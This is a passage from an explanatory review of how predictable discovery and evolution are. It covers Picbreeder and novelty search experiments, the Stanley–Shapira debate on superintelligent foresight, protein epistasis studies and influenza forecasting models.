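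In the lecture slides *The Picbreeder Experiment*, Stanley recalls branching an alien face that another visitor had bred, because he wanted more alien faces. Over the next generations, the alien's eyes moved down and became the wheels of a car. If he had wanted a car, he would never have started from the alien. An article published by SPE, a society of petroleum engineers, dates the episode to 2007. The slides pair other popular images, including a teapot, a penguin and a butterfly, with ancestors that look quite different. According to the slides, stepping stones "almost never resemble the final product".

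Chosen examples cannot establish a claim of "almost never". Secretan and colleagues show some lineages with the opposite pattern. In one, eight successive images gradually become more recognisable as a face. In another, a visitor bred a new landscape from an existing one in 14 generations.

The site's ratings provide a less selective test of whether an image's present appeal shows what it can lead to. Secretan and colleagues count 763 top-rated images, each with at least three votes and an average rating of 3.0 or more. These images had an average of 0.37 top-rated children, against 0.09 for images in general. But about four times as many visitors had branched them (1.09 per image, against 0.27). For each visitor who branched it, a top-rated image had about as many top-rated children as images in general did (0.34 against 0.33). The comparison is rough, since one visitor could branch an image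 several times, but it suggests that popular images had more successful children mainly because more people bred from them. This fits Stanley's view that a stepping stone's value is hard to see in advance.

### Breeding the same images on purpose

Woolley and Stanley (2011), in *On the Deleterious Effects of A Priori Objectives on Evolution and Representation*, asked what happens when a search aims at such an image from the start. They took six images that visitors had bred on Picbreeder and made each one an objective. They used the same kind of network and the same mutation code as Picbreeder, so they knew the software could produce every target. The main difference was that a program, rather than visitors, chose the parents by picking the candidates that looked most like the target.

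The program compared a candidate with the target on a long list of features, namely the brightness at each of 128 × 128 points and the change in brightness between neighbouring points. If a feature had the value c in the candidate and t in the target, their difference counted as

d = 1 − e^(−5|c − t|)

which is 0 for a perfect match and approaches 1 for a very poor one. The average of d over all features was the candidate's error, and its score was 1 minus the square of that error. A run succeeded if it produced an image that scored above 0.75, which means an error below 0.5.

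The researchers made 20 runs for each target. Each run had a population of 150, ten times the number of images a Picbreeder visitor saw in each generation, and could last 30,000 generations, producing up to 4.5 million candidates. By comparison, visitors saw 1,110 images over the 74 generations that led to the Skull, one of the site's best-known images.

| Target | Generations to the original | Successful runs out of 20 | Average generations in successful runs | Connections in the original network | Average connections in the copies |
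|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple | 1 | 14 | 3,774 | 5 | 23.4 |
| Crescent | 12 | 11 | 3,500 | 7 | 26.4 |
| Eye | 12 | 1 | 4,840 | 16 | 24 |
| Warp | 5 | 0 | – | 12 | – |
| Butterfly | 90 | 0 | – | 75 | – |
| Skull | 74 | 0 | – | 57 | – |

Woolley and Stanley explain the failures by comparing the two routes to the Eye. In the original lineage, the images of the first seven generations or so look nothing like an eye. In the only run that succeeded, the intermediate images resembled the target and the program improved them one patch at a time, which also explains why the copies needed larger networks. The Skull's ancestors included shapes like a crescent, a doughnut and a dish, which a search for skulls would have discarded. Woolley and Stanley add that a more accurate measure of likeness would make the problem worse, because it would penalize such ancestors even more.

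Their explanation doesn't account for every result in the table. The Simple image came from generation 1, so it had no ancestors for the program to reject, but six runs still failed to match it, and the others took thousands of generations on average. When the researchers supplied the right network structure, so that the program had to find only the strengths of its five connections, 19 of 20 runs succeeded, half of them within about 135 generations. The Warp had taken only five generations to breed, yet no run reproduced it. At least part of the failure must therefore come from the ordinary difficulty of matching one exact picture, whatever its stepping stones look like.

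The experiment also doesn't show whether breeding without a target is any better at reaching the Skull. The visitors could stop at anything they liked, and the researchers chose the targets afterwards from what the visitors had found. A fair test would restart Picbreeder many times with new visitors and count how often a skull appeared. Woolley and Stanley don't claim that it would appear often. They acknowledge that Picbreeder has shown no tendency to produce the Skull again, and they say that it consistently produces interesting images of some kind.

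If skulls are rare however one searches, the Skull was a lucky accident that nobody could have forecast, and the failure of searches that aimed at it adds little to that conclusion. If skulls turned up in most restarts, a forecaster could have predicted one in broad terms, even though a search that aimed at a particular skull would still miss it. The experiment can't distinguish these cases, but it does show that resemblance to the final image was a poor guide to the next step.

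### Searching for novelty

Picbreeder relied on people's sense of what was interesting, which no one knew how to write as a formula. Novelty search replaces that with a measure of novelty that a computer can calculate. Lehman and Stanley (2008) introduced the method in *Exploiting Open-Endedness to Solve Problems Through the Search for Novelty*, and Lehman and Stanley (2011) tested it at length in *Abandoning Objectives*. The method has five steps.

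1. Let each candidate act, and record its behaviour as a list of numbers. For a robot in a maze, this can be the coordinates of the place where it stops.
2. Measure how far this behaviour is from those of the current population and of an archive, which stores earlier candidates that were unusual in their time.
3. Average the distances to the k nearest of these behaviours to get the candidate's novelty score.
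4. Add the candidate to the archive if its score is above a set threshold.
5. Breed the next generation from the candidates with the highest scores, and start again.

As a formula, the novelty score of candidate x is

ρ(x) = (1/k) Σ dist(x, μᵢ)

where the sum runs from i = 1 to k, and μᵢ is the ith nearest behaviour. For example, with k = 3, a robot whose nearest neighbours are at distances 1, 2 and 3 gets a score of 2, and one whose neighbours are at distances 10, 12 and 14 gets a score of 12. The second robot has more chance of leaving offspring because few others have stopped near the same place. The goal plays no part in the score. The program only checks whether a robot has reached it so that it knows when to stop.

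Lehman and Stanley compared novelty search with a search that scored each robot by its straight-line distance from the goal at the end of its run. Both evolved the small neural networks that steered the robots, using the same algorithm and settings. The mazes were deceptive, meaning a higher score could lead the search away from a solution. They had dead ends close to the goal, and a robot had to move away from the goal before it could reach it. A third version gave every robot a random score, to check that novelty search was more than a random search.

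| Maze | Novelty search | Objective-driven search | Random scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medium | 40 of 40 runs | 40 of 40 | 21 of 40 |
| Hard | 39 of 40 | 3 of 40 | 4 of 40 |
| Hard, with two outer walls removed | 5 of 100 | 2 of 100 | Not reported |

In the medium maze, novelty search needed about 18,000 trials on average, compared with 56,000 for the objective-driven search. In the hard maze, measuring progress towards the goal was no more useful than assigning scores at random. The paper reports 3 successes for the objective-driven search in the hard maze but 4 in a later passage, which doesn't affect the result.

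Lehman and Stanley also found this advantage outside mazes, when they evolved controllers for a simulated two-legged robot that had 15 seconds to walk as far as it could. Over 50 runs, the controllers from novelty search walked 4.04 metres on average, compared with 2.88 metres for those from the objective-driven search. A search that rewards distance can get stuck on robots that fall a long way forwards, whereas novelty search stops rewarding a kind of fall once it is familiar.

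Novelty search could work with a coarse description of behaviour. When the researchers divided the hard maze into a four-by-four grid and treated all robots that stopped in the same square as identical, the search took about three times as long but still usually succeeded. It succeeded in just 11 of 40 runs when they described each robot only by its distance from the goal. That description does not distinguish a robot in a dead end from one on the correct route at the same distance from the goal, so the search can miss the stepping stone.

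The last row of the table shows that novelty search depends on the maze's outer walls. They limit the places where a robot can stop, so a search that keeps looking for new ones will eventually reach the goal. With two walls removed, a robot can be novel by driving ever further into the empty space outside. This is a small, literal version of Stanley's spilled milk. The results also show that a search without an objective can be very predictable. An observer who had seen earlier runs in the closed hard maze could have predicted that the next one would reach the goal and been right about 39 times in 40.

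These results don't show that all objectives fail. A score based on the length of the shortest open path to the goal, instead of the straight-line distance, would reflect how far the dead ends really are from the goal, but calculating it requires a map of the maze. Lehman and Stanley caution against concluding that novelty search is "better", and they suggest using an objective to refine solutions that novelty search has found.

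### From pictures and mazes to all inventions

Stanley and Lehman, in *Why Greatness Cannot Be Planned* (2015), extended these ideas to human achievement in general. Their argument can take the following form:

1. An ambitious result depends on a series of stepping stones, many of which don't exist yet.
2. The early stepping stones rarely resemble the result.
3. A score that rewards likeness to the result, or success at the same task, will therefore reject many of the early stepping stones and favour some dead ends.
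4. Nobody far from the result can design a better score, because that would require knowing which stepping stones lead to it.

It follows that people who aim directly at an ambitious result will usually fail, and that a forecaster far from the result can't tell which present inventions will lead to it. *Novelty Search and the Problem with Objectives* makes the third premise a matter of degree, arguing that the more ambitious an objective is, the less useful guidance it gives.

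In an interview for SuperDataScience's *Open-Ended A.I* (2022), Stanley gave the example of trying to reach the Moon by climbing a mountain. Each step brings the climber closer to the Moon but doesn't help them reach it. He suggested instead following what one finds interesting, which is far from random because it draws on a lifetime of experience. The book's example from music is rock and roll, which grew out of jazz and blues. Stanley and Lehman argue that nobody in the early 1900s could have seen it coming, and that the musicians who took those steps were not trying to create it.

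The experiments support the premises unevenly. The Picbreeder lineages illustrate the second premise but don't measure how often it holds. The third has the best evidence, since the hard maze shows clearly that a reasonable-looking score can mislead a search, and the re-evolution runs suggest the same. Any claim about foresight depends on the fourth premise, which none of these experiments tested. They tested fixed scores that used no knowledge of how mazes or image networks work. No one asked an expert to study the images on Picbreeder and predict which would have descendants that looked like vehicles. That would be a more direct test, and researchers could run it on a similar website by collecting forecasts before the later images exist.

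Extending the analogy from pictures to inventions is also difficult, because it could make inventions seem either harder or easier to foresee than they are. Picbreeder visitors chose among random changes and, when breeding, judged pictures by appearance alone. Engineers can choose their changes and often calculate the effects before building anything. Because they know what a part does, they can also see its use in a machine that looks nothing like it. These abilities make technology easier to foresee than Picbreeder images. But a maze is tiny compared with the space of possible technologies and can be mapped completely, so technology may be harder to foresee than a route through a maze.

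Stanley accepts that objectives work for modest goals, where people already have the stepping stones they need. This exception is reasonable, but it can make the argument hard to test. The United States set out in 1961 to land people on the Moon and succeeded in 1969. A defender of the argument can say that this goal was modest because rockets had already carried people into space, and may well be right. But if every planned success counts as modest afterwards, no success could count against the theory. A proper test needs someone to judge, before the attempt begins, how many stepping stones are missing.

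### Vacuum tubes and the computer

Stanley's main example from technology is the computer. ENIAC, an American electronic computer from the 1940s, contained thousands of vacuum tubes, glass devices that can switch or amplify an electric current. Engineers had developed the tubes for radio and telephones. Stanley argues that people who set out in 1844 to build a computer would have failed, because nothing about their goal would have led them to the research that produced vacuum tubes.

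History supports part of this. The English mathematician Charles Babbage designed a general-purpose computer, the Analytical Engine, in the 1830s, so he foresaw the computer about a century ahead, at least in outline. But he planned to build his machine from gears and never completed it, and his objective gave him no reason to study how electricity behaves in a glass tube.

However, vacuum tubes were not the only way to build a computer. In 1941 the German engineer Konrad Zuse completed the Z3, a slow but working programmable computer that calculated with relays, which are switches worked by electromagnets. Relays had existed since the 1830s, so people in 1844 already had this type of part. They lacked much else, including the theory of how to do logic with switches, but someone might in principle have worked that out by thinking. It is hard to prove that a particular stepping stone was necessary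 when we know only the routes that people took.

### Could a more intelligent searcher skip the steps?

The example of 1844 was central to a 2024 debate between Stanley and Liron Shapira, host of the podcast *Doom Debates*. Shapira argued that people in the nineteenth century failed to build electronic computers only because they weren't intelligent enough. In his view, a superintelligence (an intelligence far beyond any human's) could have skipped vacuum tubes in the early 1800s and built a modern computer on its first attempt. If so, the unpredictability Stanley describes would come from the limits of human forecasters, and a more intelligent forecaster would see much further ahead.

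Stanley replied that a superintelligence would have better hypotheses but would still need to test them. In his view, nobody can learn how the universe works without experiments, and people can foresee what will lead to what "only when you're very close". He added that the researchers who developed vacuum tubes were not experimenting at random, because they knew enough to recognise that the tubes had interesting properties and wanted to see where those might lead.

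The two also disagreed about evolution. Shapira pointed out that a patch of light-sensitive cells can improve through mutations that each help the animal a little, much as an optimising program gradually raises its score. Stanley accepted this on a small scale but thought it did not explain the larger history. His example was bilateral symmetry, the body plan with matching left and right sides, which appeared early in animal evolution. He considers it essential to the later evolution of intelligence, but an intelligence test would have shown no progress in the flatworms that had it.

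This example shows that intelligence tests would be a poor guide to the flatworms' future, but not that a forecaster who understood bodies and nervous systems would do as badly. Shapira had that kind of forecaster in mind. Natural selection can't reason about causes, so its failure to anticipate intelligence is weak evidence about what a reasoning searcher could anticipate.

Stanley's position is weakest on the limits of planning ability. He agreed that humans are better than chimpanzees at pursuing goals, but denied that an AI would similarly far surpass humans. When Shapira asked whether humans are near the peak of this ability, Stanley said they might be, but he didn't know. Since planning improved so much between chimpanzees and humans, he needs to explain why it would stop there. He argued that no amount of intelligence would make it possible to foresee the stepping stones, but that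 is the point in dispute.

Shapira's claim also has a gap, because modern electronics depends on facts about matter that were unknown in the early 1800s, such as the existence of the electron. A superintelligence would have had to deduce these facts from existing observations or do experiments to find them. It might have needed far fewer experiments than humans did, but to succeed "on its first attempt" it would have had to need none.

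### What evidence would decide the question

An entropy calculation helps show what intelligence can and can't do in a search. Suppose a searcher has 1,024 possible designs, exactly one of which works, and knows nothing that makes any design more plausible than another. The uncertainty is 10 bits. Testing the designs one at a time would take about 512 tests on average. A cleverer searcher might invent tests that each rule out half of the remaining designs, and would then need only 10. But a yes-or-no test provides at most 1 bit of information, so no searcher, however intelligent, can average fewer than 10 such tests.

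Here intelligence removes about 98% of the tests, which supports Shapira's view that it can save much trial and error, but some tests remain, as Stanley's view that it can't replace experiments altogether would predict. A more intelligent searcher might deduce from known facts that most of the 1,024 designs could never work, leaving fewer to test. If the known facts ruled out all but one design, it would need no tests. The disagreement is therefore largely about how much of a distant invention an able enough searcher could deduce from what people already know.

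Researchers could study this by giving the same unsolved problem to searchers of different abilities and counting the experiments each needs. If Stanley is right, the number needed for ambitious problems will level off well above zero even as searchers become more able, whereas if Shapira is right, it will keep falling until the best searchers can go straight to a working design. The problem would have to be new to all the searchers, because one that had already read the answer would appear to have foresight.

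Researchers could also test this by training a language model only on text written before a certain year and asking it to design something that people invented decades later. A working design that relied only on facts known before the cutoff would be strong evidence for Shapira's view. A failure would be weaker evidence against it, since the model might not be intelligent enough. They would need to ask for many inventions and report every attempt, because a few successes could come from luck or from hints accidentally included in the training text.

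A third approach is to measure how accuracy falls with distance. If one mistake ruins a plan, the planner faces the same problem as the forecaster of the forking search, and the chance of judging n steps correctly is pⁿ, where p is the chance of judging one step correctly. This falls below one half after 6 steps if p = 0.9, after 68 if p = 0.99, and after 692 if p = 0.999. In this simple model, making a tenth as many mistakes lets someone plan about ten times as far ahead, and there is no fixed limit. The limit that Stanley has in mind would appear if some mistakes came from facts that no one had yet observed. Better reasoning would not reduce those mistakes, so the planner could then improve p only by stopping to do an experiment.

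Even if Shapira were completely right, much of the future would remain unpredictable. Finding one route that works is enough to plan an invention, but not to forecast which route other people will take. A superintelligence in 1844 might have been able to design a computer without foreseeing that engineers would build the first electronic ones from radio parts.

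## How fast predictability decays in proteins and viruses

Stanley and Shapira could not settle how far ahead a skilled forecaster can predict, partly because nobody can rerun the history of technology. Biologists can get closer to an answer with proteins, which are small enough that experimenters can make thousands of variants and test what each one does. They can also rebuild versions that existed hundreds of millions of years ago and let them evolve again.

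### Five mutations in 120 orders

Many bacteria survive penicillin and related antibiotics by making β-lactamase, an enzyme that breaks the drugs down. Weinreich, Delaney and colleagues (2006), in *Darwinian Evolution Can Follow Only Very Few Mutational Paths to Fitter Proteins*, studied five mutations in a β-lactamase gene that together make bacteria tens of thousands of times more resistant to the antibiotic cefotaxime. If the mutations arise one at a time, they could accumulate in 5 × 4 × 3 × 2 × 1 = 120 orders, and the researchers asked how many of these natural selection could follow.

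They built all 32 (2⁵) combinations of the mutations and measured how much cefotaxime it took to stop bacteria with each combination from growing. They counted an order as open if each of its five steps raised resistance. Only 18 of the 120 orders were open.

Sign epistasis blocked the other 102 paths. A mutation shows sign epistasis when it helps in one version of a protein but is useless or harmful in another. M182T, for example, made no significant difference to the original enzyme. But in an enzyme that already had the mutation G238S, it raised resistance about 23-fold, from 1.4 to 32 micrograms per millilitre. G238S makes the enzyme better at breaking down cefotaxime, but also less stable and more likely to clump together. M182T slows the enzyme slightly but makes it more stable, which fixes a problem that G238S causes and the original enzyme doesn't have.

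The biologist John Maynard Smith compared protein evolution to a game in which players turn one word into another by changing one letter at a time, and every step must be a real word. Gong, Suchard and Bloom (2013), in *Stability-mediated epistasis constrains the evolution of an influenza protein*, repeat his example, in which WORD becomes WORE, then GORE, GONE and GENE. A player can't change R to N at the start, because WOND isn't a word, but can do so two steps later, when GORE becomes GONE.

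The 18 open orders are not equally likely. To estimate their probabilities, Weinreich's group assumed that each mutation either takes over the population or disappears before the next one arises. The probability of a route is then the product of the probabilities of its steps. If every helpful mutation had the same chance of taking over, half of all runs would follow four routes. If mutations that help more had a better chance, which is more realistic, two routes would account for half. Weinreich and colleagues concluded that replays of protein evolution might be "surprisingly repetitive".

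In Lenski's bacteria, epistasis made growth on citrate harder to predict, but here it made the route easier to predict. De Visser, Elena and colleagues explain how it can have both effects. When epistasis is weak, one can predict the outcome but not the route, because almost any order of mutations will work. When it is strong, a population may end up at any of several peaks, which are combinations of mutations that no single mutation can improve. This makes the outcome harder to predict, but once the population is heading for a particular peak, few routes to it remain.

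For the five β-lactamase mutations there was only one peak, so the outcome was also certain. But the researchers had chosen mutations they already knew worked well together. Someone forecasting the enzyme's evolution would not have known which five to consider.

### The chance that two runs take the same route

Roy (2009), in *Probing Evolutionary Repeatability*, reduced this kind of predictability to a single number, the probability that two independent runs take exactly the same route. If route i has probability pᵢ, both runs take it with probability pᵢ². The path predictability is therefore

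P = Σ pᵢ²

where the sum runs over all the routes.

Suppose there are three mutations, A, B and C. If all three help from the start and are equally likely at each step, there are six routes with probability 1/6 each, so the chance that two runs take the same route is P = 6 × (1/6)², or about 0.17. Now suppose that C helps only after A, a case of sign epistasis. The first step must be A or B, with probability 1/2 each. After A, either B or C can come next, so ABC and ACB each have probability 1/4. After B, only A helps, so BAC has probability 1/2. This gives P = 1/16 + 1/16 + 1/4 = 0.375, more than double the value without sign epistasis.

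Roy calculated P for the β-lactamase data, with one measurement updated, and then relaxed the rule that every step must be a single helpful mutation.

| Steps allowed | Open routes | P if all helpful mutations are equally likely | P if more helpful mutations are likelier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single helpful mutations | 18 | 7.8% | 20.9% |
| The same, plus reversals of earlier mutations | 27 | 7.1% | 20.9% |
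| Single helpful mutations, plus double mutations 1% as likely | 147 | 6.6% | 15.0% |
| Single helpful mutations, plus double mutations 5% as likely | 147 | 3.6% | 5.3% |
| Single helpful mutations, plus neutral ones 1% as likely | 78 | 7.4% | Not reported |
| Single helpful mutations, plus neutral ones equally likely | 78 | 1.9% | Not reported |

If all 120 orders had been equally likely, P would have been 0.8%, so epistasis made a match at least nine times as likely. The number of open routes is a poor guide to predictability. Double mutations, in which two changes happen at once, open another 129 routes, but as long as they are rare, most runs still follow the original ones. In *Adaptation in protein fitness landscapes is facilitated by indirect paths*, Wu, Dai and colleagues (2016) analysed parts of another protein's landscape in the same way and also found that a few routes accounted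 for most of the probability in each part.

A long route would be unpredictable even at the highest value in the table. As an illustration, if a protein went through ten stretches of five mutations, each with a P of 20.9% and independent of the others, the chance that two runs match all the way would be 0.209¹⁰, or about 1 in 6 million.

Having more mutations to choose from also makes replays of evolution less likely to match. *Evolutionary accessibility of mutational pathways* (2011) combines model landscapes with measurements of eight mutations in the fungus *Aspergillus niger*. It concludes that a whole genome should have an open route to its best combination of mutations, but so many alternative routes that replays would seldom repeat one. Predictability also depends on population size. *Predictability of evolution depends nonmonotonically on population size* (Szendro, Franke and colleagues,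 2012) found that predictability neither rose nor fell steadily as populations grew in simulations based on an eight-mutation landscape from the same fungus.

### Replaying evolution from ancestral proteins

The β-lactamase routes all begin from one enzyme, so they can't show how much a different past would have mattered. Xie, Pu and colleagues studied this question in *Contingency and chance erase necessity in the experimental evolution of ancestral proteins* (2021), using the BCL-2 family of proteins, which help control when animal cells destroy themselves. Some members bind to two partner proteins, BID and NOXA, while others bind only to BID. Their common ancestor bound to both, and one branch lost its NOXA binding early in animal evolution.

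The researchers inferred the sequences of extinct proteins from those of living animals and made the proteins in the laboratory. They started from six proteins, two human and four ancestral. Three could bind both BID and NOXA, and the researchers selected them to lose NOXA binding. The other three could bind only BID, and the researchers selected them to gain NOXA binding.

For each run, the researchers put the protein's gene into a virus that infects bacteria. They engineered the bacteria so that a virus could produce infectious offspring only if its protein bound as required. The viruses mutated quickly, and those with more suitable proteins took over. The researchers ran the experiment four times from each starting point. Each run lasted four days, or about 100 rounds of viral replication.

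All 24 runs evolved the required binding, so a forecaster could have predicted the function every time but would have done very badly at predicting the sequence. Of the 100 different amino-acid changes that rose above 5% frequency, 73 appeared in only one run. On average, two runs from the same protein differed in 78% of their changes, and two runs from different proteins differed in 92%. Runs from the two most distant proteins selected to gain NOXA binding produced 40 different changes, only 1 of which appeared from both starting points.

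Xie's group used "chance" for differences between runs from the same start, and "contingency" for the extra differences between runs from different starts. These correspond, respectively, to Beatty's unpredictability and causal dependence. The group measured how much each increased genetic variance, the probability that two randomly chosen variants differ. Chance raised it by 30% on average, contingency by 80%, and the two together multiplied it by about 2.4.

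Contingency also grew with the evolutionary distance between the starting proteins. For two proteins as far apart as human MCL-1 and human BCL-2, whose lineages split near the origin of animals, contingency raised the variance by about 100%, three times the effect of chance. Ancient proteins evolved new binding as readily as modern ones, and the effect of chance was almost the same across about a billion years.

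To find out why history mattered, the researchers took sets of mutations that had worked in one protein and put them into others. The mutations had the same effect in only one of the 12 swaps, which was between the two most similar proteins. Changes during the family's history had repeatedly opened some evolutionary routes and closed others, even while the binding stayed the same.

Chance, by contrast, played a role because several sets of mutations could have the same effect. When human MCL-1 evolved to lose NOXA binding, all four runs acquired the same important mutation, but it worked only in combination with other mutations, which differed from run to run.

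These results look very different from the repetitive replays that Weinreich's group expected, but the β-lactamase calculation considered five chosen mutations, while the BCL-2 proteins could use any that arose. The protein's function may also matter. Xie and colleagues expect evolution to be more repeatable for functions with strict structural requirements, such as speeding up a reaction, than for binding.

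Function was not always predictable either. The researchers selected for proteins that bind to NOXA but not BID, a combination that had never evolved in this family. Human MCL-1 evolved it easily, but two variants of human BCL-2 that had evolved the same binding as MCL-1 in earlier runs died out under the same selection. Two variants are a small sample, but they show that proteins with the same function can differ in their ability to evolve a new one.

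The laboratory conditions may also have affected how repeatable evolution was. Large populations and strong selection on a single gene should make evolution more repeatable than in nature. But a BCL-2 protein in an animal cell also interacts with other partners, so fewer versions of it may survive natural selection, which would have the opposite effect.

### How long knowledge of a mutation lasts

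The swaps showed that mutations can lose their effects, but not how quickly. Park, Metzger and Thornton (2022) measured the speed in *Epistatic drift causes gradual decay of predictability in protein evolution*. They studied steroid hormone receptors, which attach to DNA and control gene activity, and focused on the 76 amino acids that bind the DNA.

The researchers made nine versions of this section, seven reconstructed ancestors and two modern ones, spanning 700 million years of evolution. In each version they tried all 19 possible replacements at each of the 76 positions, which makes 1,444 mutations per version and almost 13,000 in total. They put each variant into yeast cells that glow more brightly the better the section works. This let them follow the effect of a single mutation from one version to the next.

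About 60% of the mutations had significantly different effects in different versions, and 22% improved the protein in one version but weakened it in another. On average, each amino-acid change established during the protein's history altered the effects of about 60 possible mutations.

Most of this happened gradually. For 92% of the mutations whose effects changed, the best description was Brownian motion, a random walk made of many small steps with no preferred direction. If d is the share of the sequence that has changed and σ is the mutation's own rate of drift, the typical change in its effect is

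σ√d

so the sequence must change four times as much for the effect to drift twice as far. This is the pattern one would expect if a mutation interacts weakly with many parts of the protein. The other 8% changed abruptly, probably because of strong interactions with a few parts.

Park's group then worked out how long a measurement stays useful. They compared the effects of mutations in pairs of versions and calculated r², which is 1 if the effects in one version predict those in the other perfectly and 0 if they are no help. They found that r² falls roughly exponentially as the sequences diverge:

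r² = 2^(−d/h)

Here h is what they call the mutation's memory half-life, the divergence at which r² has dropped to one half. The shortest half-lives were about 3%, or only two or three amino-acid changes in this protein. At that rate r² falls to about 0.1 after 10% divergence, or roughly eight changes.

The table compares the ancestor of all steroid receptors with a modern human receptor. Their sequences differ by 42%.

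| Memory half-life | Share of mutations | r² between ancestor and human receptor |
|---|---|---|
| Under 50% | About a quarter | 0.10 |
| 50% to 200% | 20% | 0.68 |
| Over 200% | 54% | 0.98 |

So even a single protein has no single forecast horizon. Someone with complete data on the ancestor could have accurately predicted how more than half of the mutations would act in its human descendant, but almost nothing about another quarter. Much of what stayed predictable was which mutations don't work. Most of the mutations that showed no sign of epistasis destroyed the protein's function in every version, and only 5% of all mutations had a constant effect that wasn't destructive.

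The short-lived effects matter because they determine which evolutionary routes are open. Of the mutations in this group that the ancestor could have tolerated, 90% became too harmful in at least one of its descendants. Of those that were too harmful at first, 55% later became tolerable. A forecaster could not tell which group a mutation belonged to from its position or the amino acids involved. A reasonable estimate of how fast its effect drifted required measurements in about five versions of the protein.

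A mutation's half-life can be used to estimate a probability distribution for its future effect, but not to predict whether the mutation will occur. Park and colleagues argue that even complete knowledge of every interaction would not make the protein's evolutionary path predictable, because each step depends on earlier ones that happen partly by chance.

Both ancestral studies suggest that, for these proteins, old runs are no harder to predict than young ones. The effect of chance was nearly constant in the BCL-2 family, and the average rate of drift in the steroid receptors ranged only from 0.7 to 1.4 times its mean between periods. In both cases, predictions get worse with distance but not with the age of the process, as in the search that takes its likelier fork with probability 0.9. This doesn't refute Stanley's idea that new organisms create opportunities for others, because an experiment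 on a single protein leaves out those other organisms.

Newer work suggests that the decay can be overstated. *Origins and breadth of pairwise epistasis in an α-helix of β-lactamase TEM-1* (2026) finds that the interactions between mutations in part of this enzyme can be partly recovered from the sequences of its distant relatives. These interactions must therefore have lasted a long time, which argues against models where interactions change quickly as the sequence does. Schmelkin, Chung and colleagues (2026), in *Epistasis plays a limited role in driving entrenchment during neutral protein evolution*, question a related effect, entrenchment, in which an established mutation becomes harder to reverse because later ones depend on it. Slow decay is consistent with Park's data, in which most mutations had long half-lives.

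### Forecasting influenza

Influenza evolves fast enough for forecasters to find out within months whether they were right. Their forecasts help vaccine makers, who have to update vaccines regularly to match the strains that will be circulating.

Epistasis affects influenza proteins much as it affects β-lactamase. Gong and colleagues recreated every step of a 39-mutation path that an influenza protein had taken, and also put each mutation alone into the starting protein. Several were harmful there, although the virus had acquired them without ill effects. These mutations made the protein less stable, but during the virus's evolution, stabilizing mutations had come before or with them.

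In 2014 Marta Łuksza and Michael Lässig published a model that forecasts which clades, or branches of the virus's family tree, will grow. Lässig and Łuksza (2014), in *Can we read the future from a tree?*, explain that differences in fitness connect the past of a population with its future, since fitter individuals tend to leave more descendants. In the simplest version of this idea, a clade with present share xᵢ and growth rate fᵢ will have, after a time t, the share

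xᵢ e^(fᵢt) / Σ xⱼ e^(fⱼt)

where the sum runs over all the clades that exist now. For example, a clade with 10% of infections and a growth rate 2 per year higher than everyone else's would reach about 45% after a year.

The growth rates are hard to estimate. In their model, Łuksza and Lässig distinguished mutations at the sites that antibodies recognise, which can help the virus escape immunity, from mutations elsewhere, which they assumed to be slightly harmful. According to *The effects of a deleterious mutation load on patterns of influenza A/H3N2's antigenic evolution in humans* (2015), the model correctly identified 93% of growing clades and 76% of declining ones.

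In *Predicting evolution from the shape of genealogical trees*, Neher, Russell and Shraiman (2014) used no specific knowledge of influenza. Their "local branching index" measures how much the family tree branches near a strain. Dense branching means the strain has many close relatives, which suggests that its lineage has recently been spreading well. The 2015 paper describes their success rate as comparable to Łuksza and Lässig's.

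*Limited Predictability of Amino Acid Substitutions in Seasonal Influenza Viruses* (2021) shows that success of this kind can be misleading. Researchers had judged the branching index successful because the strain with the highest score was genetically close to the future population, yet the index seemed to contain no information about whether a particular mutation would take over. Both results can hold because a typical strain near the centre of today's population is likely to be closer to next year's population than a randomly chosen strain is, whichever mutations spread. That may be good enough for choosing a vaccine strain, but it falls short of predicting how the virus will evolve.

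Rodríguez-Horta and Barton (2026) report more encouraging results in *Sequence-structured fitness landscapes predict influenza evolution*. They estimated how much each mutation contributes to fitness by pooling information from related variants, then simulated the virus's evolution forwards. Their simulations predicted both the fate of circulating mutations and the make-up of future populations. They did better than a model without selection and a model in which each variant keeps its own growth rate, as in the formula above.

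*Concepts and methods for predicting viral evolution* (Meijers, Ruchnewitz and colleagues, 2024) forecasts clade shares up to one year ahead, using virus sequences, infection numbers, how well antibodies recognise each strain, and other properties of the viruses. By contrast, Lenski's fitness curve held for 30,000 generations, but it described an average in a constant environment.

Missing data accounts for some of the limits on influenza forecasts. Surveillance captures only a small fraction of the possible sequences, which makes growth rates hard to estimate, and the rates change as people become immune to the common strains. Better data can reduce these problems, but the formula's sum would still leave out any clade that doesn't exist yet. The further ahead one looks, the more of the virus population will descend from mutations that have not happened. Even a mutation that evades immunity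 well may fail if it happens to arise in a virus that also carries harmful ones.

### Whole organisms and software

Results from a few proteins and one kind of virus may not apply to others. Park's group expect epistatic drift to be common, since the parts of every protein depend on one another, but expect its speed to vary with the protein's structure, its function and the selection acting on it. The review *Epistasis and evolution* (2023) describes similar work on the spike protein of SARS-CoV-2 and related viruses, so the evidence is no longer limited to steroid receptors.

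In whole organisms, exact mutations should be even harder to predict, because a population can often solve a problem by changing any of many genes. Xie's group note that whole-organism experiments with selection that many genes can respond to have found virtually no repeatability. But traits that combine the effects of many genes can be easier to predict, as fitness was in Lenski's bacteria. One therefore can't apply a half-life for the effects of mutations in a protein to an animal's body plan or behaviour. Weinreich's group left open whether interactions between different molecules restrict evolution as much as those within a single enzyme.

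Applying these results to software is a larger extrapolation still. Proteins usually change by one amino acid at a time, so a single harmful mutation can block a route. A search that rewrites many lines of code at once could skip the harmful intermediate, as Roy's double mutations did on a small scale. Programmers also try to divide their code into parts that depend on one another as little as possible, so the effect of an edit should stay predictable for longer than the effect of a mutation in a tightly folded protein. But where parts of a program depend on one another, an edit that improves one version may break the next.

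Researchers could measure the decay in software with a version of Park's experiment. They would save programs from several points along a lineage, apply the same set of edits to each, and record how quickly each edit's effects stop matching across programs as the programs diverge.

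## Mathematical definitions of growing unpredictability, from 2012 onward

The forecasts for proteins and influenza all started from a list, either of possible mutations or of existing clades, and calculating entropy requires a list too. Some researchers think no complete list exists for evolution as a whole, and others have looked for definitions of growing unpredictability that don't need one.

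### Possibilities that nobody could have listed

Longo, Montévil and Kauffman (2012), in *No entailing laws, but enablement in the evolution of the biosphere*, compare evolution with physics. A physicist begins by choosing a phase space, the set of all states a system could be in. For a planet, a state can be a position and a momentum. Planets can be chaotic and therefore hard to predict far ahead, but the physicist knows from the start which states are possible. Longo's group argue that evolution has no fixed phase space because the features that matter to organisms come into existence along the way, so "we do not even know what 'can' happen".

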